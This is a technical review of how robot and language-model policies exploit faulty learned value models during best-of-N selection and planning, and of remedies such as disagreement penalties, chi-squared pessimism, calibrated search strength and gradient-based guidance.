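At a given decision, best-of-4 makes any kind of chunk at most four times as likely as it is under the policy alone. It can execute a chunk from the rarest 1% of what MolmoAct2 proposes in some state at most 3.9% of the time. At least 96% of the time, the robot executes something the policy proposes quite regularly, so unusual candidates can't account for most of what it did.

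In unchanged scenes, MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.2% of the time alone and 8.2% with best-of-4. Suppose that every failure comes from a single fatal chunk, such as one that knocks the target off the table. The base policy then draws no fatal chunk in 97.2% of episodes. Best-of-4 draws four times as many chunks, so it draws no fatal chunk in 0.972⁴, or 89%, of episodes. Success should therefore be at least 89%, even if the critic always ranks fatal chunks first. This holds for any number of decisions, provided that the other choices don't lead the robot into states where fatal chunks are more common.

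So isolated fatal mistakes can't explain a fall to 8.2%. Poor choices must have added up, or taken the robot to places where the policy's later proposals were worse. A simple example shows that adding up can be enough. Suppose an episode has 20 decisions, 30% of the chunks the policy proposes are poor, and the robot fails if at least half of the executed chunks are poor. The base policy fails in 4.8% of episodes. If the critic always ranks poor chunks first, best-of-4 executes a poor chunk whenever any of the four is poor. This raises the chance of a poor choice at each decision from 30% to 76%, which is within the fourfold limit, but the robot now fails in 99.7% of episodes.

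Poor chunks of this kind could be ordinary, such as ones that move too slowly or hover just short of the object. The base policy recovers from an occasional one, but a critic that scores hesitation highly would select such chunks repeatedly.

Another possibility is that successive chunks conflict. If one chunk starts to pass an obstacle on the left and the next heads right, the arm may make no progress even though either route would work. However, the base policy also starts each chunk from fresh noise, so its chunks can conflict in the same way. Selection would make this worse only if the route the critic scored highest kept changing between chunks.

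Most likely, MolmoAct2's critics tended to rank worse chunks above better ones, and repeated selection turned this tendency into near-certain failure. An uninformative critic would have been harmless, like the random choice in the earlier controls. Repetition and incoherence don't explain why SmolVLA avoided this failure, because the robot executed ten actions per decision with both policies, giving SmolVLA just as many opportunities to compound its errors or change direction.

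Two further tests would help check this. Choosing at random among the same four candidates would rule out a fault in how the software generated or executed them. Applying the critic at only one decision per episode would show how much of the damage depends on using it repeatedly.

### The effect of more training labels

Bakshi and Bose tested best-of-N with scorers that differed only in how much data they were trained on. The base policy was a small network trained to imitate scripted demonstrations in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They generated candidates by adding random noise to the policy's action, and trained the scorers on pairs of actions ranked by a simulated labeller.

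Taking one noisy action at each step earned an average return of 755 for opening a drawer and 878 for sliding a plate. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, best-of-16 earned 530 and 375. On the plate task, selection was already harmful at N = 4. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, selection beat one noisy action on both tasks at every N tested.

In this setup, even a perfect scorer only recovered the returns that the policy's original action earned without noise (898 and 1,111). The result is therefore better evidence of how scorers fail than of how much selection can add.

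Most of their experiments used the score-weighted planner described earlier. At each step, it sampled 256 sequences of 20 actions around the imitation policy's plan. The number of samples stayed fixed, and a temperature set how strongly the weights favoured the top scores. Gentle search used a temperature of 3, and hard search used 0.01, which is close to taking the single best sequence. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated walking robots.

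| Task and labels | Imitation policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd-sourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd-sourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic pairs | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human pairs | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic pairs | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row with a learned scorer. On Hopper, hard search lowered the return even with a perfect scorer, so scorer error doesn't explain the whole loss. Part of it comes from planning over a short horizon, because a plan that is good over the next 20 steps can still make the robot fall later.

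Extra labels helped hard search less reliably than they helped best-of-N. With 2,000 synthetic pairs, hard search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task and instead raised it from 899 to 948. On the plate task, it still cut the return from 977 to 319. On the window-opening task, hard search helped with every amount of data tested.

### Held-out accuracy is a poor warning

Researchers usually test a scorer on comparisons kept out of training. On this test, the drawer scorer trained on human labels had an accuracy of 0.97, the highest of any scorer Bakshi and Bose trained. Hard search with this scorer opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while gentle search with the same scorer opened it in all 20. The imitation policy opened it in 10 of 10.

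The labels were accurate. One of the authors compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing the true returns, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that had a clear winner. The problem was the 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart. The robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they kept only the clear pairs in their true order. A planner compares many similar options, so the scorer has to rank close cases correctly. Training treated the 55 pairs as ties, which gave the scorer no information about which option was better, and the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

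They also measured how well each scorer ranked the planner's own proposals. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer pairs had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 at individual steps in its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals. Switching to camera images did not help, as the planner opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs with an image-based scorer whose held-out accuracy was 0.87.

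Xu and colleagues saw a related problem with action chunks. A critic trained with the CQL penalty could give the demonstrator's action a high score on held-out demonstrations, but it ranked eight of the policy's own proposals less reliably. A robot with no demonstration to choose has to rank the policy's attempts, which is harder than distinguishing them from a demonstration.

Kim and colleagues validated their critics by showing that successful episodes received higher values than failed ones, and that values rose as successful episodes progressed. A critic that ignored the action could pass this check, because the camera image alone often reveals how close the robot is to finishing. Best-of-N depends on differences in value between actions in the same state, which the check doesn't measure.

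### What separates the good cases from the bad ones?

The cleanest evidence that conservative training helps comes from the two V-GPS critics, which shared a policy, tasks and robot datasets. The critic trained with the conservative penalty did better at every N on the eggplant task. Kim and colleagues took a different precaution, lowering a candidate's score when their ten networks disagreed about it, but this could not protect against mistakes that all ten made.

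More data helped in Bakshi and Bose's best-of-N test, and the scorers in *DiVeR* and in Korniak and colleagues' paper, which learned from robot attempts, kept improving results up to N = 32. But learning from the policy's own behaviour isn't enough to make a critic safe, because the MolmoAct2 critics learned that way too. Such data may contain few failures if the policy is very capable, and it covers what happens after the policy's usual sequence of choices, not after a critic has selected the same kind of chunk ten times in a row.

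When the base policy is stronger, choosing among its samples can improve performance less and reduce it more. This fits the light-bulb results and those of Bakshi and Bose, who found that search helped on the window task, where the return without search was low, and hurt on the drawer and plate tasks, where the imitation policy was already close to the best possible. It doesn't fully explain the MolmoAct2 result. With objects in new positions, that policy succeeded only 23% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet best-of-4 reduced its success to 1.2%.

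The most useful predictor seems to be how well the scorer ranks the policy's own candidates in the same state. In 11 of Bakshi and Bose's 13 settings, this ranking correlation predicted the initial effect of search on the true return of the sampled plans to within 6%. But accurate ranking at the start does not guarantee a good episode. In most of the settings where search did harm, the scorer ranked candidates less accurately in the states that hard search reached than in those the imitation policy visited. Measuring the correlation requires the true outcomes of several candidates from one state, which are easy to obtain in a resettable simulator but laborious to obtain on a real robot.

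Nearly all this evidence comes from simulation, and much of it from few trials. Most of Bakshi and Bose's planner results are averages of 10 runs, their scorers were small networks, and the human labels came from two people. The real-robot trials of V-GPS, RoboMonkey and *DiVeR* each used one value of N, so they can't show where a decline would begin. Researchers would need about 390 trials at each value of N to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 60% to 50%, or nearly 2,000 trials to test five values.

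## What limits the exploitation of a faulty value model?

A faulty value model does harm when it gives a bad candidate action a high score and the robot acts on it. Researchers have tried lowering the scores of doubtful candidates, selecting less aggressively, and training the value model on the actions that selection favours. Others use the value model to adjust a single action instead of choosing among samples.

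### Subtracting disagreement between critics

A common precaution is to train several critics on the same data, each from a different random start, and subtract their disagreement from their average:

score = mean(Q₁, …, Q_M) − λ · standard deviation(Q₁, …, Q_M)

Suppose five critics all rate a familiar grasp at 0.60, but rate an odd one at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The odd grasp has the higher average, 0.62. With λ = 1 its score drops to 0.31, and the robot picks the familiar grasp.

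Bakshi and Bose tried this penalty with five scorers and their hardest search setting. On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, the average return rose from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, it opened in only one run of ten. On the plate task, the return fell slightly, from 436 to 406. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the penalty works when the planner finds states that the scorers overrate by different amounts, as on the drawer task with synthetic labels. In the other two cases, the planner seemed to choose plans that looked good only by chance, and the scorers agreed about those plans.

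Agreement among critics is weak evidence of accuracy, because critics trained on the same data have the same gaps. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. If each network's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, disagreement measures only the independent part. A factor of 2.8 would then mean that nearly 90% of the variance in each network's error is shared. Adding more networks would not reveal the shared part. The critics in the MolmoAct2 run already had this protection, but it did not prevent the collapse.

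### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Another approach measures how unusual a candidate is. Yu and colleagues call their version caution, and tested it on language models. They trained a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary answers. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error can serve as a penalty:

score = reward − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖²

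The idea reverses curiosity, a method that encourages a learning agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it predicts badly. Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
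| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, the only one of the three sets whose training questions the predictor had seen. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. The method in the last row ignores the reward model and picks the most typical answer. It did best on the two sets other than GSM8K because the reward model was a poor guide there, so ignoring it helped more than reducing its influence.

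The second network's prediction target also matters. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the outputs of a random network, a standard choice in curiosity methods, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

A novelty penalty would penalize a clever new grasp as much as a clumsy new one, and it would not stop the robot from choosing a common action that the critic overrates. Most of the action chunks that best-of-4 executed with MolmoAct2 must have been ones the policy proposes fairly regularly, so a novelty penalty would probably not have prevented that collapse.

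*Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to robots with a method called TACO. Anti-exploration is a term from offline reinforcement learning for keeping an agent away from actions unlike those in its data. TACO also caches part of the policy's computation so that drawing several candidates does not make the robot's movements jerky. Across five real-world experiments, the paper reports a 16.0% improvement in performance over the policy alone. In one example, π0 alone often hesitated while grasping a marker pen, but it did not with TACO. These results show that the method can help on real hardware, but not whether performance would hold up as N grows.

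GEM combines both kinds of penalty. Wang and colleagues score each candidate as

score = mean(Q) − λ · standard deviation(Q) + w · z

where z measures how typical the action is of the recorded data. A separate model, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the recorded actions, gives each candidate a log-probability. Then z is the number of standard deviations by which that log-probability exceeds the average for the current candidates. With w = 0.5, an action with z = −2 beats one with z = 1 only if the rest of its score is at least 1.5 points higher.

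Raw log-probabilities vary widely between states, so without this standardization a given w could dominate the choice in one state and have no effect in another. However, z compares the candidates only with one another, so if all 50 are unlike anything in the data, the least unusual still gets a good z.

Wang and colleagues tested GEM on D4RL, a set of simulated control tasks, where its results were competitive but not the best. On one HalfCheetah dataset it scored 54.4, compared with 48.3 for IQL, 51.1 for IDQL and 68.2 for the best method. They use 1,024 candidates by default because adding more brought little further benefit. These results are encouraging for the scoring rule, but the tasks have simple actions and no camera images. Fitting a reliable mixture of Gaussians to π0's action chunks would be much harder, because each chunk contains 350 numbers.

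### Selecting less aggressively

Keeping N small limits exploitation, but it also makes it less likely that a good action is among the candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses this trade-off using regret, the gap in average true reward between some good policy π* and the actions that selection executes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R · C/N + ε · √N

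R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's proposals. C is the average of π*(a)/μ(a) over the actions that π* takes, so it is large when the base policy μ rarely proposes those actions. As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include good actions, and the second rises because selection exploits more of the scorer's errors.

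With the best choice of N, this bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error. The best guarantee any method can have is about √C · ε. If better training cut the scorer's error to an eighth, the guarantee for best-of-N would improve by a factor of four and the ideal one by a factor of eight. The paper proves that no choice of N closes this gap in general.

The softmax rule controls the strength of selection with β, which leaves N free to grow. But its weights are exponential in the score, so if scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a large N can make a rare action up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely. According to the paper, the distribution the rule approaches as N grows can also fail to meet the ideal guarantee, whatever the value of β.

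*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes inference-time pessimism, which penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The best policy under that penalty uses the weights from Bakshi and Bose's theorem, with β in place of λ:

w = max(0, (score − c)/β)

Suppose the policy only ever proposes the four mug grasps from earlier, each equally often, with scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.45 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The robot takes the handle 62.5% of the time and the rim 37.5% of the time, and never tries the other two.

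With real candidates, the procedure is:

1. Draw N candidates from the policy, score them, and find the c that makes their weights average 1.
2. Go through a set of N candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability w/M, where M is the weight that the highest possible score would get. Execute the first one accepted.
3. If every candidate is rejected, execute a fresh draw from the policy.

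The largest possible weight is R/β + 1, which is 11 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Drawing more candidates makes the procedure follow the intended distribution more closely without raising this limit. Under best-of-N, the limit is N.

The choice of chi-squared comes from the bound on a scorer's average error over the selected actions, e · √(1 + χ²). Penalizing chi-squared directly limits how much error selection can pick up. The resulting regret, again without constants, is at most

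√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

once N is larger than about R/β times a logarithmic factor. N does not appear in the bound, so performance never has to fall below this level however many candidates the software draws. With C = 4, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.025, each of the three terms is 0.1. For the same scorer, the error term of best-of-N is 0.35 at N = 50 and 0.5 at N = 100, and it keeps growing.

The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above that bound. Choosing the best β also requires the values of ε and C, which engineers usually don't know.

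The paper's experiments with language models compared pessimism, at its best β, with best-of-8,192. With Phi-3-Mini answering GSM8K questions and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Across three tasks and four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the better reward models, best-of-N often did just as well. Yu and colleagues object that pessimism discourages all unusual answers equally, including those the reward model scores correctly.

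How hard a planner searches seems to matter more than the formula it uses for the weights. In Bakshi and Bose's planner, exponential and chi-squared weights gave similar true returns when they moved the same KL distance from the planner's proposals. Chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving less. With both at the hardest setting, chi-squared weights raised the return on HalfCheetah from 262 to 364 but did almost nothing for the drawer or the plate.

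### Setting the strength from 100 comparisons

Bakshi and Bose's theorem gives the best strength if the scorer's error spread is known. Their calibrated rule estimates that spread from how well the scorer ranks the planner's own proposals. The first three steps happen once, before deployment:

1. Collect 100 pairs of proposals from the planner, and have a person or a simulator rank each pair by true return.
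2. Find the share p of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order, and convert it to a correlation, ρ = sin(π · (p − ½)). This formula is exact if scores and returns are jointly Gaussian.
3. Compute κ = √(1 − ρ²), the estimated fraction of the score spread that is error. If ρ is zero or negative, set κ to 1.
4. At each control step, sample 256 action sequences around the imitation policy's plan and score them with the average of five scorers. Multiply the standard deviation of the scores by κ to get the error spread σ.
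5. If ρ is zero or negative, weight all the sequences equally. Otherwise use the chi-squared weights, with the temperature λ at which λ · √χ² = σ.
6. Execute the first action of the weighted average.

Worked through for Gaussian scores, the rule gives the top-scoring of the 256 sequences these weights:

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation ρ | Error fraction κ | Weight of the top sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
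| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 17.5 |

An equal share is a weight of 1, and picking only the top-scored sequence would give that sequence a weight of 256. The rule is therefore cautious even with a good scorer. It also tolerates some bad luck in the sample of pairs. A scorer that ranks at random would get 60 or more of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time, and even at 60 the search would only mildly favor high-scoring sequences.

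The next table compares the remedies by average true return. The temperature in the second-to-last row adjusts automatically but uses no ranked pairs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
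| Hard search, disagreement penalty | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With a simulator ranking the pairs, the calibrated rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return. Some of the improvement on the drawer task with synthetic labels comes from averaging five scorers, which also raised hard search's score from 504 to 611. Averaging did not help on the plate task.

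Although the calibrated rule limits harm, it often fails to improve on the imitation policy. On the drawer and plate, it never beat the imitation policy and did no better than weighting all the proposals equally. With human labels, it turned search off, which was the right decision, but an engineer could get the same result by removing the scorer. The rule did better than the imitation policy on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah, while the automatic temperature beat the imitation policy on both. On the window-opening task, where even hard search helps, the rule lost some of the gain because it was too conservative.

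In tests at 2,042 individual states, Bakshi and Bose gave the cautious rule the true error spread, and it never lowered the expected return. Hard search had a larger average gain in 10 of 13 settings, but its loss at the worst state ranged from 1.6 to 8 standard deviations of return. A robot makes many decisions per episode, so it is likely to reach such a state eventually.

The rule can fail if the person ranking the pairs makes the same mistakes as the scorer. One of the two authors ranked 100 pairs to calibrate a scorer that had learned from that author's labels. The rule then relied too much on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked the pairs, the rule barely searched and the drawer opened every time. Random ranking errors are less dangerous because they lower the measured agreement with the scorer, which makes the rule search less.

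Part of this failure came from ties. Both people called about 70% of the pairs too close to rank, and the remaining pairs were presumably the easy ones, which make the scorer look better than it is. After a correction for ties, the first author's comparisons also led to success in all ten runs. The correction used the share of ties and required no further labels, but Bakshi and Bose tested it on only one task.

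### Labelling what the planner actually does

The remedies so far work around the scorer's mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also tried to correct them by labelling the planner's own behaviour. They trained a scorer on 250 pairs from the original data, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting episodes. With the new scorer, hard search on the drawer task achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 with a scorer that used the same total number of labels.

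The drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs, so the return was lower than the imitation policy's 898. Adding the disagreement penalty made every run succeed and raised the return to 975, about what the planner achieved with 2,000 labels from the original data. This is the only result with 500 labels in which hard search beat the imitation policy on this task.

New labels help because they cover the states and actions where selection had gone wrong. For scorers that are linear in known features, Bakshi and Bose prove that the number of labels needed before search is safe grows in proportion to a coverage factor, which measures how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labelled pairs did. Labelling the planner's own trajectories lowers this factor. With the new scorer, the planner may then propose other trajectories that the labels do not cover, so a robot might need several rounds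 of labelling. Bakshi and Bose ran one round on one simulated task, with synthetic labels.

The MolmoAct2 critics lacked such data because they learned only from the policy acting alone. Running best-of-4 and recording the failures would supply it for retraining. Repeated rounds of new episodes may also partly explain why Korniak and colleagues' critic kept helping up to N = 32. On a real robot, though, collecting this data means letting a bad critic choose the arm's actions, which could break things.

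### Adjusting one action instead of choosing among many

A critic can also guide a flow policy at each step of generating an action, as in QPILOTS. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method with essentially the same update, called Q-guided flow, or QGF. Let a be the half-finished action at time t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, and let v be the direction in which the policy would move it. Each step has three parts:

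1. Estimate the finished action by following v all the way: â = a + (1 − t) · v.
2. Compute the gradient g of the Q-value at â, the direction in which small changes raise the value fastest.
3. Take the next step along v + g/β instead of v.

Zhou and colleagues compared QGF with best-of-N on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, using the same IQL critic for both. QGF did better than best-of-4 and slightly worse than best-of-16, which took far more computation because the policy has to generate every candidate in full. Applying QGF to four candidates and picking the best one matched best-of-16.

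The critic here was trained on at least 100 million recorded steps, and best-of-16 did not noticeably exploit it. QGF reached Q-values close to those of best-of-N, so it was about as effective at finding high-scoring actions. These experiments show that gradients are an efficient way to use a good critic, but they provide less evidence about whether gradients are safer with a bad one.

Gradient-based methods can also exploit a critic. A simpler method than QGF takes the critic's gradient at the half-finished action a instead of the estimate â. The critic learned only from finished actions, so its gradient at a is unreliable. This method achieved higher Q-values than best-of-N, but it performed poorly on the tasks and its actions were the furthest from the data. Even with QGF, too large a push lowered performance by moving actions away from the data. Training the critic on a half or a quarter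 of the data also lowered performance on some tasks, while training the base policy on less data made little difference.

Gradient methods also lack best-of-N's cap on the density ratio. A gradient can lead to an action the policy would never propose, so no comparable limit applies to how much more often the robot does something harmful.

### Adjoint Guidance Flow

QGF computes the gradient at a rough estimate of the finished action and does not account for how the remaining steps would change the effect of its adjustment. Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF), the method that Kim and colleagues compared with best-of-N, accounts for those steps. It generates the whole action, computes the critic's gradient there, and carries that gradient back through the steps to find how a small change at each one would affect the final value. This is slow, so they train a small network to predict the result. The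 robot then uses the policy and this network without the critic.

The network's training target comes from maximizing

Q(final action) − (1/2β) · (total squared size of the pushes)

so a smaller β keeps the result closer to the original policy. In use, AGF took less than a third as long per step as QGF.

Kim and colleagues gave all the methods the same critics. QAM, in the last column, changes the policy's weights. For each of the others they chose one setting per suite, and the table averages over the suites:

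| Policy and benchmark | Policy alone | Best-of-N | QGF | AGF | Fine-tuned with QAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 67.9% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 44.0% | 45.6% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| MolmoAct2, LIBERO-Pro | 75.0% | 4.3% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

In the last row, critics that ruined best-of-N did no harm when they guided small changes. Kim and colleagues explain that small changes stay near the policy's usual actions, where the critic has enough data. This explanation is incomplete, because most of the chunks that best-of-4 executed were also fairly usual. A critic may rank two very different chunks badly but still have a useful gradient around each one. The changes may also have been too small to do much damage.

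The table can overstate the gains because it uses the strength that worked best on the same tasks it reports. When Kim and colleagues chose the strength on all but one task and tested it on the remaining one, AGF's gain fell from 3.6 to 2.8 points with SmolVLA and from about 1.1 to 0.3 with MolmoAct2. On this evidence, AGF avoided the collapse with MolmoAct2 but hardly improved the policy.

The real-robot results are better. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned MolmoAct2 for a six-jointed arm, then tested it with and without guidance from the same starting positions. They used the guidance strengths from simulation without adjusting them on the robot.

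| Task | Paired episodes | Policy alone | QGF | AGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a ball on a plate | 50 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Open a box, put the ball in, close it | 25 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Both | 75 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 84.0% |

AGF succeeded in 17 episodes where the policy alone had failed, and failed in 4 where the policy alone had succeeded. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. Much of the improvement on the longer task came from opening the box. The policy opened it in 15 of 25 episodes alone and in all 25 with AGF. QGF might have done better if its strength had been tuned on the robot. The test did not include best-of-N, so it gives no evidence of how selection with these critics would have behaved on the arm.

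Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AGF learns from the critic's gradient and can't correct a poor value function. It also needs a separate set of critics and a separate guidance network for each task.

### Fine-tuning against the same critic

Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) also carries the critic's gradient back through the flow, but uses it to train the policy. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, QAM had the highest average success rate of any method with SmolVLA, but with MolmoAct2 it cut success from 75.0% to 56.3%. They suggest that a model of that size needs more careful training than QAM received in about 40 minutes, the time AGF took. Exploitation of the critic could also have contributed, and the success rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

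Zhou and colleagues found QGF competitive with the best of several methods that train the policy against the critic. When they increased the networks from 0.8 to 3.2 million parameters, QGF's performance rose nearly fourfold on five tasks, while QAM's did not improve. QGF still did better than QAM when it used a critic trained using QAM's own actions. The comparison may not hold for VLAs, which are thousands of times larger than these networks.

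Fine-tuning also lacks the reversibility of QGF, AGF and best-of-N. QAM fixes the strength of the critic's influence in the policy's weights during training, so changing it requires retraining or restoring the old weights.
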